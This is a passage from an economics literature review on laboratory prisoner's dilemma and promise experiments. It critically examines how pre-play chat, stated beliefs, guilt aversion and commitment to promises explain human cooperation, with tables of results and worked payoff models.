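Andres recruited 132 students at the University of Potsdam in May 2022. Of these, 42 played the harsh game without chat, and 30 played in each of the other three treatments. Everyone played five supergames, each with a new partner. In the chat treatments, partners could write freely for 60 seconds before the first round, as long as they did not reveal who they were. Andres allowed no chat after that, so that players could not apologise for a defection and negotiate a fresh start. The screen labelled cooperation "A" and defection "B". In the first round of the first and last supergames, after choosing but before learning the outcome, each player used a slider to show how likely she thought it was that her partner had cooperated.

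| Percentages | Mild, no chat | Harsh, no chat | Mild, chat | Harsh, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief a selfish player needs to cooperate | 33 | 80 | 33 | 80 |
| Mean belief, first supergame | 55 | 35 | 82 | 85 |
| Mean belief, last supergame | 41 | 16 | 82 | 68 |
| First-round cooperation, first supergame | 53 | 36 | 90 | 87 |
| First-round cooperation, last supergame | 53 | 19 | 100 | 70 |
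| First-round cooperation, all supergames | 51 | 22 | 97 | 78 |
| Cooperation in all rounds | 44 | 15 | 92 | 72 |

Chat raised first-round cooperation over the five supergames by 46 percentage points in the mild game and by 56 in the harsh one, and both differences are significant at the 1% level. In the 2024 version of the paper, Andres estimates that chat also cut the share of players whose strategy was to always defect, from 79% to 13% in the harsh game and from 37% to zero in the mild one.

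Players without chat cooperated less in the harsh game, as Blonski and colleagues had found (p = 0.025 over all supergames). In all five supergames, players with chat also cooperated less in the harsh game, but the difference was 3 points in the first (p = 0.409) and 30 points in the last (p = 0.035).

Andres's argument depends on this second result, which is the weaker of the two. Players in the same group of six influence one another through their choices, so he compared whole groups, and each chat treatment had only five. The tests are one-sided, and a two-sided test would roughly double the p-values. Over all five supergames, the first-round difference has p = 0.055. If we count every round, p is 0.193 for the last supergame and 0.072 for all five together, although the third supergame shows a clear difference on either measure. The sucker's payoff probably matters after a chat, since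 the difference always has the same sign, but ten groups are too few to show how much.

The effect also took time to appear. Even without chat, the difference between the games was not significant in the first supergame (p = 0.375). Beginners may not have thought much about the worst outcome until a partner inflicted it on them.

### What the players expected

At first, the beliefs seem to support Andres's explanation. Players who had talked were much more confident in their partners than players who had not, in both games and in both supergames. Their average belief lay between 68% and 85%. In seven of the eight cases, the average belief was on the side of the selfish player's threshold that his explanation predicts. The exception is the harsh game with chat in the last supergame, where the average belief was 68% and a selfish player needed 80%. But the median player there reported 85%,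 so at least half of the players were confident enough to cooperate for money alone.

Andres did not pay players for accurate answers, because earlier experiments had found that paying for beliefs can change how people play afterwards. He also asked only twice, to disturb play as little as possible, as Gill and Rosokha (2022) had done in *Beliefs, Learning, and Personality in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*. There is some reason to trust the answers. Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel (2024), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, found that beliefs in repeated dilemmas are generally accurate and make sense of the strategies people choose. In the harsh game, the Potsdam players' average belief was always within three points of the actual cooperation rate.

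But the accuracy of players' beliefs makes it harder to treat those beliefs as the cause of the extra cooperation. If a minute of friendly chat had made people reluctant to hurt each other, accurate players would have expected their partners to cooperate more, and Andres would have found much the same results. Players also reported their beliefs just after choosing, when someone who had cooperated had a reason to tell herself that her partner had too.

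A better test would compare players who hold the same belief, with and without chat. Andres's appendix makes a rough version of this comparison by splitting the players in each treatment at their median belief and counting the cooperators in each half. In the first supergame of the mild game without chat, the more confident half all reported beliefs above 64%, and 14 of the 15 cooperated. With chat, all 15 players in the more confident half cooperated. High confidence therefore seems to be enough for cooperation, with or without chat. But a selfish player in the mild game needs a belief of only 33% to cooperate, so nearly everyone in these groups should have cooperated for the money alone, and a taste for cooperation could hardly have raised the rate.

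The harsh game would be a sharper test, because a preference could make a visible difference among people with beliefs of, say, 50 to 75%. But Andres's split does not isolate this group, because the more confident half without chat includes everyone who reported more than 30%, while the more confident half with chat starts at 89%.

Even without chat, selfishness and reported beliefs don't seem to explain all of the cooperation. In the last supergame of the harsh game without chat, 8 of the 42 players cooperated. The average reported belief was 16%, with a standard deviation of 26 points, so at most five players could have held a belief of 80% or more. At least three players therefore cooperated even though their stated beliefs gave defection the higher expected payoff. They may have had a taste for cooperation, made a slip, or set the unpaid belief slider carelessly. The slider also records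 only how likely a player thinks cooperation is, not how sure she is of that estimate. *Does Communication Increase the Precision of Beliefs?* (Bruttel and Petrishcheva, 2024) measured that certainty separately.

### What the players wrote

The two chat treatments produced 150 conversations. Andres corrected the spelling, turned each word into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and combined the numbers for each chat. An algorithm then grouped chats with similar numbers, without predefined categories. Apart from a couple of chats that contained only greetings, it found two types of about equal size. In one type, players mostly agreed to choose A and used words such as "perfect" and "super" and smiling faces. In the other, they discussed both A and B and used words such as "risk" and "trust". Two student assistants who read the chats arrived at similar categories, classifying 59%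 of the chats as agreement and 41% as discussion.

Andres reads chats about both actions as evidence that players were still uncertain when they chose. The 2024 version supports this with figures from the harsh game. In the last supergame, players whose chat was only about A reported an average belief of 95% and cooperated in every round, while players who discussed both actions reported 59% and cooperated 56% of the time. In the first supergame, though, the two kinds of chat led to similar beliefs (89% and 83%), and players who discussed both actions cooperated slightly more (79% against 72%).

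Players who talked about risk may well have been distrustful already. By the fifth supergame, someone whose earlier partners had broken their word had good reason to raise the subject and to expect another broken promise. The grouping doesn't show whether the talk caused the distrust or resulted from it. The words "risk" and "trust" also fit both accounts, since a player might write "trust me" to change what her partner expects or to make herself feel obliged.

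Andres and Bruttel (2025), in *Communication and collusion in oligopoly experiments*, later studied the content of chats on a larger scale. They pooled the original data from experiments in which participants play competing firms that earn more together by keeping prices high but more individually by undercutting. Agreements on specific behaviour explained the strong effect of talk on collusion. Other topics, including joint benefit, threats of punishment, and promises or trust, had no effect. This fits the idea that talk works by settling what each side will do. It counts somewhat against the idea that appeals to trust raise cooperation by themselves, although an agreement to choose A is also a commitment that people may dislike breaking.

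### Why the sucker's payoff cannot decide the dispute

Andres presents his account as an alternative to Kartal and Müller's, but the two models make the same prediction about the sucker's payoff. In both, a lower sucker's payoff reduces cooperation. After a conversation, the payoff stops mattering in Kartal and Müller's model only if every defector is honest, and in Andres's only if p equals 1, which is an equivalent condition. The Potsdam result is therefore evidence against the view that talk removes all doubt, but not against tastes for cooperation, fixed or changing.

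Suppose a conversation makes mutual cooperation worth 5 extra points a round to a player in the harsh game. Her gain from cooperating with a cooperator doubles from 20 points to 40, and the belief she needs to cooperate falls from 0.8 to 0.67. If instead the conversation makes breaking her word feel as bad as losing 12 points, or about 7 cents, the belief she needs is 0.68, which is also the average that players reported at the end. In both cases she would still cooperate less readily in the harsh game than in the mild one, because she would lose 80 points instead of 10 if her partner defected.

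The accounts differ over beliefs. Andres uses the same p after talk for both games, but in Kartal and Müller's model p has to match actual cooperation, so it should be lower in the harsh game. Players' reported beliefs fit Kartal and Müller's model. Without chat, players expected much less cooperation in the harsh game than in the mild one, and by the last supergame so did players with chat. The sucker's payoff therefore seems to affect cooperation partly through trust. This isn't evidence for a taste for cooperation, because selfish players who learn from experience would also lose trust in a game where partners defect more often.

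Using one belief for both games also makes it hard for Andres to choose the value. In 2023 he suggested about three quarters, based on the data. At that belief the threshold in the harsh game is 0.79, above the actual continuation probability of 0.75, so selfish players should defect even after talking, but 78% of players cooperated in first rounds. In the 2024 version he uses 0.9, close to the median belief in the chat treatments. This lowers the threshold to 0.65, below the continuation probability, but he took the number from the same experiment whose results it is supposed to predict.

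Even with a belief of 0.9, the thresholds do not account for the size of the effects. First-round cooperation was 78% in the harsh game with chat and 51% in the mild game without it, though their thresholds were nearly the same (0.65 and 0.67). Differences in belief between players may explain this. Without chat, beliefs in the mild game varied a great deal, and many players may have fallen below the 33% they needed, whereas after a chat most players were confident. Trust would still be the explanation, but it would depend on how beliefs are spread across players, which a single p leaves out. Talk may also have done something besides raise trust.

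Andres registered his predictions about the sucker's payoff before collecting data, but not his predictions that talk would raise beliefs and cooperation. In June 2022, a month after the experiment, he gave a seminar on the results. Its abstract, *Communication and Strategic Risk in the In(de)finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, which misprints his surname as Anders, states that "the theory does not capture the cooperation enhancing effect of communication possibilities". The 2023 paper fills that gap by assuming that talk raises beliefs, an assumption Andres seems to have added after he knew what the model had to explain. Few people would doubt that talk raises cooperation, even without a registered prediction, but the higher cooperation in this experiment is a poor test of a model that assumes more trust in order to produce it.

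In the 2024 version, a retitled discussion paper from the University of Potsdam's Center for Economic Policy Analysis, Andres presents the threshold mainly as a tool for prediction. Authorities could use it, for example, to predict when firms that can talk will form a cartel. He names only one other study of how talk affects the choice among equilibria, which Boczon, Vespa and colleagues (2025) have since published as *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty*. For prediction, the threshold doesn't have to explain why people trust each other after talking, but it does need a value of p that holds in new games. The Potsdam experiment provides values only for the two games it used.

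### Assigning beliefs to players

Andres has since worked on a way around the problem that reported beliefs may be effects of other things. In *Payoffs, Beliefs, and Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Andres, Bruttel and Nithammer (2024) planned an experiment in which nobody talks and the experimenters set each player's belief. Players choose between grim trigger and always defect, and the computer matches them with a partner only afterwards. Before choosing, each player is told the probability that this partner will be someone who chose grim trigger, which is 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. These probabilities are assigned at random, so people with strong tastes for cooperation should be equally common in all three groups. Any difference in cooperation between the groups must then come from the belief.

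Each player faces three games at nine discount factors. In the basic game T, R, P and S are 80, 75, 50 and 45. One variant raises the temptation payoff by 20 points, and another lowers the sucker's payoff by 20. For selfish players the model predicts these critical discount factors:

| Assigned belief | Basic game | Temptation 20 points higher | Sucker's payoff 20 points lower |
|---|---|---|---|
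| 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.51 | 0.24 |

Trusting players should react strongly to the temptation payoff (T) and hardly at all to the sucker's payoff (S), because a player can earn T only if the partner cooperates and S only if the partner defects. Distrustful players should show the reverse pattern. Andres and colleagues planned for about 250 participants and finished collecting data in February 2024. The University of Potsdam's page *Juri Nithammer* lists the paper as work in progress. If the predictions hold, the experiment will show that trust by itself can change cooperation in the way Andres assumes. Because it includes no conversation, it cannot show whether trust is what conversation changes.

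The same reasoning suggests a test that could distinguish changed tastes from changed beliefs. For a player with belief p, one more point of temptation lowers the expected advantage of cooperating by p points, and one point less of the sucker's payoff lowers it by 1 − p. A taste for mutual cooperation, or a dislike of lying, adds to the advantage of cooperating but leaves both figures unchanged. Suppose players start with a belief of 0.5. If talk only strengthened their tastes, a 10-point rise in the temptation would still matter as much as a 10-point cut in the sucker's payoff. If talk raised their belief to 0.9, the same rise would matter as much as a 90-point cut. Beliefs that shift with the payoffs, as they did in Potsdam, would blur the comparison, so experimenters would have to measure them in every game. They would also have to vary both payoffs among players who can chat, but Andres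 varied only the sucker's payoff.

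## How beliefs move during a chat: Bruttel and Petrishcheva's measurements

Andres asked players what they expected only after they had chosen, so he could not measure how their beliefs changed. Bruttel and Petrishcheva (2024), in *Does communication increase the precision of beliefs?*, asked the same people this question three times, once in a game without talk, then just before and just after a five-minute chat. They wanted to know whether talk makes players more optimistic about a partner, more certain about her, or both.

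### Optimism and precision

Two players can both think a stranger has a 60% chance of cooperating but differ in how precise that belief is. One believes that strangers are much alike, each about 60% likely to cooperate. The other believes that some strangers almost always cooperate and others almost never do, and she can't tell which kind she has met. The first player's belief is more precise, so a friendly message should change it less.

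In Bruttel and Petrishcheva's model, every possible partner has a defection risk. These risks follow a normal distribution with mean μ and precision ρ₀, where precision is one divided by the variance. A chat gives the player a noisy signal s of her own partner's risk, with precision ρ. Her new estimate of that risk is the weighted average

(ρ₀μ + ρs)/(ρ₀ + ρ),

and its precision is ρ₀ + ρ. She cooperates if the estimate lies below the highest risk she is willing to accept.

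Suppose the average risk is 40% and a player's chat suggests 10%. If the signal is as precise as what she knew before, she settles halfway, at 25%. If it is three times as precise, it gets three quarters of the weight, and she settles at 17.5%. If she accepts a risk of up to 20%, she cooperates only after the more precise signal. A more precise signal also raises her estimate more when the chat goes badly. If the chat suggests 70%, she settles at 55% after the less precise signal and at 62.5% after the more precise one.

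A player who understands how informative chats are should not expect a chat to make her more optimistic on average, because if she did, she should already be more optimistic. Bruttel and Petrishcheva therefore predicted that optimism would rise when players learned that they were about to talk, and that the talk itself would change only the precision of their beliefs. They preregistered these predictions in *Belief Precision and Communication* (Bruttel and Werner, 2023), where Petrishcheva appears under her other surname, Werner.

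A change in the precision of beliefs can change how many people cooperate, even if the average belief stays the same. Suppose ten players each think the chance of cooperation is 60% but need 75% before they will cooperate themselves, so none of them does. A chat then raises the estimate to 90% for five players and lowers it to 30% for the other five. The average is still 60%, but five people now cooperate. If they had needed only 50%, the same chat would have reduced the number of cooperators from ten to five.

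### Three measurements

The 144 participants played a one-round prisoner's dilemma at the University of Potsdam in autumn 2023. Mutual cooperation paid 50 points each and mutual defection 20 each. If only one player defected, the defector earned 80 and the cooperator 10. Everyone played once without communicating, then chatted with a new partner and played again. In the chat, they could write anything that did not identify them. They learned their partners' choices only at the end.

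Before each choice, participants said whether their partner was more likely to cooperate or defect, then rated their confidence on a slider from "blind guess" to "absolutely sure".

| Percentages | Game without chat | Chat game, before talking | Chat game, after talking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players who cooperated | 44 | | 64 |
| Players who thought cooperation likelier | 56 | 76 | 86 |
| Average certainty | 70 | 77 | 89 |
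| Approximate average probability of cooperation | 54 | 70 | 82 |

All the changes in the top three rows are significant at the 1% level. The bottom row gives the answers as probabilities, with "absolutely sure" of cooperation as 100%, a blind guess as 50% and "absolutely sure" of defection as 0%. This conversion assumes that optimists and pessimists were equally sure of themselves. The assumption seems harmless, since Bruttel and Petrishcheva calculate 83% for the last figure from the individual answers.

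The share of optimists rose by 30 points, and 20 of those points came before anyone had written a word. Cooperation also rose by 20 points, so players roughly foresaw the effect of talking. We can't tell from this how they expected talk to work, because someone who expects a chat to build trust and someone who expects it to make people feel bound by a promise would both become more optimistic. In explaining their prediction, Bruttel and Petrishcheva suggested that players would foresee talk activating social preferences.

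During the chat, 21 of the 34 players who had expected defection changed their minds, while only 7 of the 110 who had expected cooperation did. Players who became optimistic typically had partners who wrote that "both" should choose the cooperative action and answered "yes". Players lost their optimism when their partner wrote more about the defecting action or replied with a lukewarm "ok".

The average probability also rose, from about 70% to 83%, which contradicts the prediction that talk would leave average optimism unchanged. The share of optimists is a poor test of that prediction because it can change while the average stays the same, as in the example of the ten players. Only 64% of players cooperated, so the chat made expectations less accurate. Of the 144 players, 124 expected cooperation after the chat and 52 then defected, so at least 32 must have expected cooperation from someone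 who defected.

In Andres's harsh game, by contrast, average beliefs after a chat were close to actual cooperation even in the first supergame. This may be because someone who promises to cooperate has an incentive to keep the promise if their partner believes it in the repeated game, but not in a single round.

### Why a belief should matter in a single round

A selfish player in this experiment defects whatever she expects her partner to do. Defecting earns her 30 points more than cooperating if the partner cooperates and 10 more if the partner defects. At four points to the euro, that is €7.50 or €2.50 if the computer draws that decision for payment. The more she trusts her partner, the more she expects to gain by defecting, from 20 points on average if she thinks the chance of cooperation is 50% to 28 if she thinks it is 90%. The highest risk that a player will accept, which the updating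 model takes as given, must therefore come from something other than money.

Caring about the partner's earnings isn't enough, because it can make a player cooperate less as her trust grows. Consider someone who values each point for the partner at half a point for herself. She would cooperate with a defector, which costs her 10 points and gives the partner 60, but not with a cooperator, which costs her 30 and gives the partner 40. A fixed lying cost has the same problem. If she had a lying cost of 25 points instead, she would keep her promise only while she thought the chance that her partner would cooperate was below 75%.

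Trust can raise cooperation only if what a player wants depends on what the partner does. A taste for mutual cooperation has this property. If that taste is worth 40 points to a player, she cooperates once she thinks the partner is at least 50% likely to cooperate. Guilt aversion and a dislike of ending up far ahead of the partner can work similarly.

### Cooperation among people with the same belief

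Bruttel and Petrishcheva's estimates imply that without a chat, 65% of players who said they expected cooperation cooperated themselves, compared with 16% of those who said they expected defection. After a chat, the rates were 73% and 10%.

These figures allow a rough comparison of people who hold the same belief with and without talk. If optimists and pessimists had kept cooperating at 65% and 16%, the larger number of optimists alone would have raised cooperation from 44% to about 59%, which is three quarters of the actual increase. The remaining quarter comes mostly from optimists cooperating more often after talking, but the gap between 65% and 73% could easily be due to chance in groups of 81 and 124. It could also have arisen because optimists were surer of their partners after a chat.

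By this calculation, the chat mostly turned pessimists into optimists, and optimists behaved much as they had before. Many optimists already had some motive besides money, or they would have defected in both games. However, the calculation assumes that beliefs drive choices. If the chat made people want to cooperate, that new preference could again show up as optimism.

Among optimists, who expected their partner to cooperate, certainty hardly mattered without a chat. The estimates imply that 63% of half-certain optimists cooperated, and 66% of completely certain ones. After the chat, those figures were 58% and 76%. Bruttel and Petrishcheva attribute the difference to social preferences. They argue that the fear of being exploited is enough to make a confident pessimist defect, but a confident optimist will cooperate more only if she also cares about the other person's payoff, and without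 a chat people do not care enough. They therefore explain this last result by a change in preferences, although they designed the study to measure beliefs.

The evidence for that change is weak. The coefficient on an optimist's certainty is 0.16 without talk, with a standard error of 0.42, and 1.01 after the chat, with a standard error of 0.50. Only the second differs significantly from zero, but the two may not differ significantly from each other, since the gap of 0.85 has a standard error of about 0.65 if we treat them as independent. Optimists also cooperated four times as often as pessimists before anyone had talked, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people cared too little about their partners until then.

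### What the certainty question measured

The way Bruttel and Petrishcheva paid for answers raises a further difficulty. A participant won either 60 or 30 points for an assessment, and her chance of the larger prize depended on how close her answer came to what her partner did. To work out that chance, the computer combined her predicted choice and her certainty into a single number between 0 and 10. A player who knows that six strangers in ten cooperate maximises her chance by answering "cooperate" with 20% certainty, which the computer converts to a 6. A player with only a vague hunch of 60% should give the same answer. The stated certainty therefore measures how far a belief is from an even chance, not its precision in the model's sense.

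Bruttel and Petrishcheva recognized that participants might have read the question this way. To check, they asked for an ordinary percentage after the second decision. The average was 79%, four points below the 83% they had calculated from the two-part answers. They treat this gap as a lower bound on how much the chat raised precision. But both numbers come from answers given after the chat, so the gap doesn't measure what changed during it, and a difference in wording might also have caused it.

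The fixed order of the games is another weakness. Everyone played without chat first, because Bruttel and Petrishcheva feared that a chat would affect what people expected in a later game without one. That reason is sensible, but expectations may have risen partly because players were facing the same decision again. Certainty increased from 70% to 77% before the chat began, when players had learned nothing about their new partners and the model predicted no change. A group that played twice without chat would have shown how much of the early rise in certainty and optimism came from practice.

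### Beliefs in repeated games without talk

In a repeated dilemma, a selfish player can have good reason to act on her beliefs, so beliefs and choices are easier to connect. Aoyagi and colleagues studied a game in which T, R, P and S were 63, 51, 39 and 22 and the continuation probability was 7/8. In that game, a player who thinks there is at least a 19% chance that her partner plays grim trigger expects to earn more from grim trigger than from always defecting. From the fifth supergame on, players reported in every round how likely they thought their partner was to cooperate. In the first rounds of late supergames, 94% of those who put the chance above 50% cooperated, compared with 39% of those who put it below.

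Those players were too pessimistic by 11 percentage points at the start, whereas participants in Bruttel and Petrishcheva's one-round game were too optimistic. Talk could therefore raise cooperation in the repeated game by correcting players' pessimism. Once play began, beliefs followed events closely. Players who had cooperated and met a defection cut their estimate for the next round by more than 40 points on average. Pairs that had cooperated for seven rounds put the chance of an eighth above 95%.

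Aoyagi and colleagues also used changes in beliefs between rounds to work out which strategies players expected their partners to use. Suppose a player says there is a 60% chance that her partner will cooperate in the first round, and the partner can only always defect, always cooperate or play grim trigger. She must then put 40% on always defect. If she defects, sees the partner cooperate, and now puts the chance of further cooperation at 10%, she must have put 6% on always cooperate and 54% on grim trigger, because only a partner who always cooperates would keep cooperating after she defected.

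Most players chose strategies that earned about as much money as possible given the beliefs recovered in this way. The main exception was the estimated 11% of players who always cooperated. They mostly expected their partners to do the same, and defecting against such partners earns more, so Aoyagi and colleagues suggest that these players cared about others' payoffs. But a good fit between beliefs and strategies doesn't prove that the beliefs came first. Players who always defected expected every partner to always defect, though only about 9% did. They may have learned to be suspicious, or they may have assumed that others were like themselves, which psychologists call the false consensus effect.

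Gill and Rosokha (2022), in *Beliefs, Learning, and Personality in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reduced the influence of experience by asking for beliefs before players had met anyone. Their 394 participants at Purdue University chose one of ten strategies for each of 25 supergames, and in the first and last they also estimated how many others would choose each strategy. Initial beliefs accounted for 36% of the variation in cooperation in the first supergame, and updated beliefs for 23% in the last. The assumption that others are like oneself cannot fully explain these results, because 60% of players expected at most 20% of others to choose the same strategy as they did.

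Gill and Rosokha found that players who scored high on a trust questionnaire reacted more strongly to cooperative partners than to uncooperative ones, while low scorers reacted more strongly to uncooperative partners. High scorers were no more optimistic at first, but by the end they cooperated more and expected more cooperation. A friendly message might likewise change a trusting reader's beliefs much more than a suspicious reader's.

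Aoyagi and colleagues found no significant evidence that asking about beliefs changed first-round cooperation, once they allowed for experience. In one-round games, however, people's choices often don't follow from their stated beliefs. In *Online Appendix for Beliefs in Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel list earlier experiments in which between 49% and 89% of choices were the best reply to the player's stated belief. The rates were lower where people played only once or got no feedback, and both were true of Bruttel and Petrishcheva's participants.

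### Adding a chat

Nobody could talk in the experiments of Aoyagi and colleagues or Gill and Rosokha, but both designs would work with a chat. Experimenters could let a random half of the pairs talk before the first round and then ask for beliefs in every round. They would need a game in which a selfish player cooperates only when fairly sure that the partner will too. In Gill and Rosokha's least generous version, with T, R, P and S at 50, 32, 25 and 12 and a continuation probability of 0.75, the player needs a belief of at least 81%. Experimenters could then compare players with and without a chat who report the same belief, say 50% to 75%, which Andres's data did not allow.

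Recovering players' beliefs round by round would also show whether a chat leads them to expect forgiveness or retaliation. A player who expects to be forgiven has more money to gain from an occasional defection.

A player's own intentions would still influence what she reports. One remedy is to ask outside observers, who have no choice of their own to justify. Aoyagi and colleagues' appendix describes an experiment in which such observers predicted players' actions, though the accuracy of their predictions varied a great deal. Outsiders who read a chat could report how much cooperation the words alone would lead a stranger to expect. Another remedy is to infer trust from a choice that depends on it even for a selfish person. In Bruttel, Fromme and Werner's *Suspicion and Communication*, a sender recommends an action to a receiver, and there is a small chance that their interests conflict.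 How far the receiver departs from the recommendation measures her suspicion, and open chat substantially reduced that suspicion.

Even a perfect measure of what players expect their partners to do would leave out their second-order beliefs, which guilt aversion depends on. Gill and Rosokha recommend that future experiments ask about both kinds of belief.

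## Keeping a promise or avoiding guilt: the one-shot promise experiments

A person who deals with a stranger only once has no future relationship to protect. If she also moves last, he cannot respond to her choice, so trust in him cannot explain why she keeps a promise to him. In *Promises and Partnership*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) put people in this position and measured their second-order beliefs, meaning what they thought the other player expected of them. Economists have argued ever since about whether people kept their promises because of those beliefs or because they had promised.

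### A partnership with hidden effort

In Charness and Dufwenberg's game, player A decides whether to enter a partnership with player B. If he stays out, each gets $5. If he enters, B can take $14 and leave him nothing, or she can roll a die. If she rolls, she gets $10 whatever the result, and he gets $12 unless the die shows a one, in which case he gets nothing. Rolling costs B $4 and gives A $10 on average. If A gets nothing, he can't tell whether B took the $14 or rolled a one. In some sessions at the University of California, Santa Barbara, B could first write A a message.

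A selfish B never rolls, whatever she wrote. Charness and Dufwenberg propose that B is guilt-averse. Let τ be her second-order belief, the probability she thinks A puts on her rolling. She then thinks he expects 10τ dollars, and he gets nothing if she doesn't roll. Her utility is

U(roll) = 10 and U(don't roll) = 14 − γ × 10τ,

where γ measures her sensitivity to guilt. She rolls when γτ is at least 0.4. Someone with γ = 0.6 rolls only if τ is at least two thirds, so a promise that raises τ from 0.5 to 0.8 changes what she does. A fixed lying cost L gives a different second term:

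U(don't roll) = 14 − L if she promised this partner to roll, and 14 if she did not.

A person with a lying cost of $4 or more keeps her promise whether or not the partner believed it.

Messages from B raised the share of Bs who rolled from 44% to 67% and the share of As who entered from 56% to 74%. When Charness and Dufwenberg raised the payment for staying out to $7, fewer people cooperated, but messages still raised the share of Bs who rolled from 25% to 49%. Messages from A to B did not increase the share of Bs who rolled (39%).

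After everyone had chosen, each B guessed how likely the As who entered thought it was that a B would roll. In all five treatments, Bs who rolled guessed 15 to 30 percentage points higher than those who did not. Messages from B also raised the average guess, from 46% to 64% in the $5 game. Charness and Dufwenberg read this as support for guilt aversion. They point out that a fixed dislike of lying could not explain why guesses and choices were correlated even where B could not send a message.

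But the guesses explain only a small part of the effect of promises. In the two treatments with messages from B, 79% of those who promised rolled, against 33% of those who did not. Those who promised guessed 63% on average, and those who did not guessed 55%. In Charness and Dufwenberg's regression, an eight-point difference in guesses changes the chance of rolling by at most nine percentage points, but the actual difference was 46. Part of the mismatch may come from the question, which asked about As in general and not about the A who had read B's promise.

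The regression was meant to rule out a lying cost. It compares Bs who could write with Bs who could only read a message from A, at the same guess. Neither of the two coefficients that separate the groups differs significantly from zero, but together they put the writers ahead by roughly 20 percentage points at a guess of 60%. Both coefficients are imprecise, so the regression neither confirms nor excludes a lying cost.

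### Switching partners after the conversation

In those data, the people who had promised also thought their partners expected something of them. Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, separated the promise from that belief. He had 192 students in Jena chat in pairs before anyone knew who would decide. Each sent two short messages, and 79% promised to roll. The computer then made one member of each pair the dictator, who chose between the same two options as B, with the payoffs in euros.

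The computer then switched half of the pairs, so that the dictator was matched with someone who had chatted with another person. The dictator learned of the switch and could read her new partner's earlier chat, but the recipient did not know whether a switch had happened. A recipient who had received a promise therefore expected just as much whether or not his current dictator had made it, and the dictator knew this.

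Guilt aversion predicts that a dictator who has promised to roll will treat her own partner and a recipient who holds somebody else's promise alike. But dictators who had promised rolled 73% of the time if they stayed with their partner and 54% of the time if they faced a recipient who held somebody else's promise (p = 0.03). Their second-order beliefs in the two cases were not significantly different, at 0.80 and 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1. When switched dictators faced a new partner who had received no promise from anyone, their second-order belief fell to 0.62, but they still rolled 52% of the time, close to the 54% for recipients who held a promise.

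Vanberg concludes that people prefer to keep their word, and adds that this preference may well work through guilt. The two theories disagree about whether the guilt comes from disappointing someone else's expectations or from breaking an obligation.

In Vanberg's data, chatting with a partner made no visible difference to dictators who had made no promise. Of these dictators, 52% rolled for the partner they had chatted with and 54% to 56% rolled for a stranger. This is some evidence against the explanation that dictators who kept their partners cared about them more because they had talked. However, only 75 of the dictators who kept their partners had made no promise, and a chat that produced no promise was probably not a warm one.

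### Changing what the partner expects

Vanberg showed that people don't feel bound by expectations that someone else created, but left open whether they care about expectations they created themselves. Ederer and Stremitzer (2017), in *Promises and expectations*, tested this with 280 students in Los Angeles by holding the promise constant and varying the expectation. A dictator could write to a recipient, who then decided whether to stay in the game. A random device then determined whether the dictator could pay him at all, with a chance of 5/6 if the device was reliable and 1/6 if it was unreliable. Both players learned which device they had, but only the dictator learned whether she could pay.

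After the same promise, a dictator who could pay might therefore face a recipient who expected up to $10 or one who expected no more than $2. Dictators chose a performance level a between 0 and 1, which gave the recipient 12a dollars and left the dictator 14 − 4a dollars. Those who had promised gave an average of $7.08 with the reliable device and $6.48 with the unreliable one (p < 0.01). Among dictators who had sent no message, or a message without a promise, giving did not differ significantly between the devices.

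Ederer and Stremitzer therefore propose conditional guilt aversion, in which expectations matter only to someone who has made a promise:

U(a) = 14 − 4a − μ(γ/k) × [max(12ρτ − 12a, 0)]ᵏ.

Here μ is 1 after a promise and 0 otherwise, ρ is the chance that the device lets the dictator pay, and τ is the performance she thinks the recipient expects if she can pay. The term in square brackets is how far she falls short of his expectation. With the exponent k, guilt can grow faster than the shortfall.

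The effect is real but small. By Ederer and Stremitzer's measure, promisers thought their partners expected $7.18 with the reliable device and $1.28 with the unreliable one. That extra $5.90 of expectation raised giving by 60 cents, or about ten cents per dollar. Guilt alone also cannot explain the general level of giving. With the unreliable device, no recipient could reasonably expect more than $2, so a dictator moved only by guilt would have given no more than that. Promisers gave more than three times as much. To account for this, Ederer and Stremitzer add altruism to the model, and they estimate that slightly under half of the dictators felt no guilt of this kind.

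Promisers gave $2.16 more than other dictators, over three times the difference between the devices. This gap reflects both the effect of promising and differences between people who do and don't make promises.

Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Promises, Expectations & Causation*, varied both promises and expectations. They ran Vanberg's game in Rome and announced, after the chat, that the chance of a switch was either 25% or 75%. Recipients who held a promise trusted it less when the dictator was probably a stranger, and dictators foresaw this. Among promisers who stayed with their partners, the second-order belief was 0.80 when the chance of a switch was 25% and 0.65 when it was 75%. These promisers kept their promises 51% and 58% of the time, respectively, so higher expectations did not make them more reliable. Whether dictators had made the promise themselves mattered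 only when switches were common, when 58% rolled for their own partner and 28% for a stranger who held someone else's promise. When switches were rare, the figures were 51% and 47%.

*Promises and Partner-Switch* (Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and Papa, 2021), the last paper in this series, contradicted Vanberg's result. It returned to the original partnership game, in which only B writes and only B can let the other down, and moved half of the As who had entered to a different B. Bs who had promised rolled almost as often for a stranger who had received a promise from someone else as for their own partner. They rolled less often for a stranger who had received no promise, as guilt aversion predicts.

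| Percentage of promisers who rolled | For the partner they promised | For a stranger with someone else's promise | For a stranger with no promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanberg, two-way chat | 73 | 54 | 52 |
| Di Bartolomeo and colleagues, two-way chat, 25% switched | 51 | 47 | 24 |
| Di Bartolomeo and colleagues, two-way chat, 75% switched | 58 | 28 | 27 |
| Di Bartolomeo and colleagues, one-way message | 74 | 70 | 59 |

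Di Bartolomeo and colleagues suggest that the form of communication explains the reversal. In Vanberg's game either player might end up deciding, and each could answer the other, so two promises to roll amount to an informal agreement. People may keep an agreement for its own sake but keep a one-sided promise because the other person expects them to. The difference could also come from the participants, since Vanberg's were German students and the others were Italian. Several cells in the second and third rows are also small, with 21 to 72 decisions each.

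The chats in Vienna and Potsdam resemble Vanberg's much more than they do the one-way messages. Both players wrote, both had a choice, and typically one proposed cooperating and the other agreed. If the distinction holds, the commitment explanation is more relevant to repeated dilemmas.

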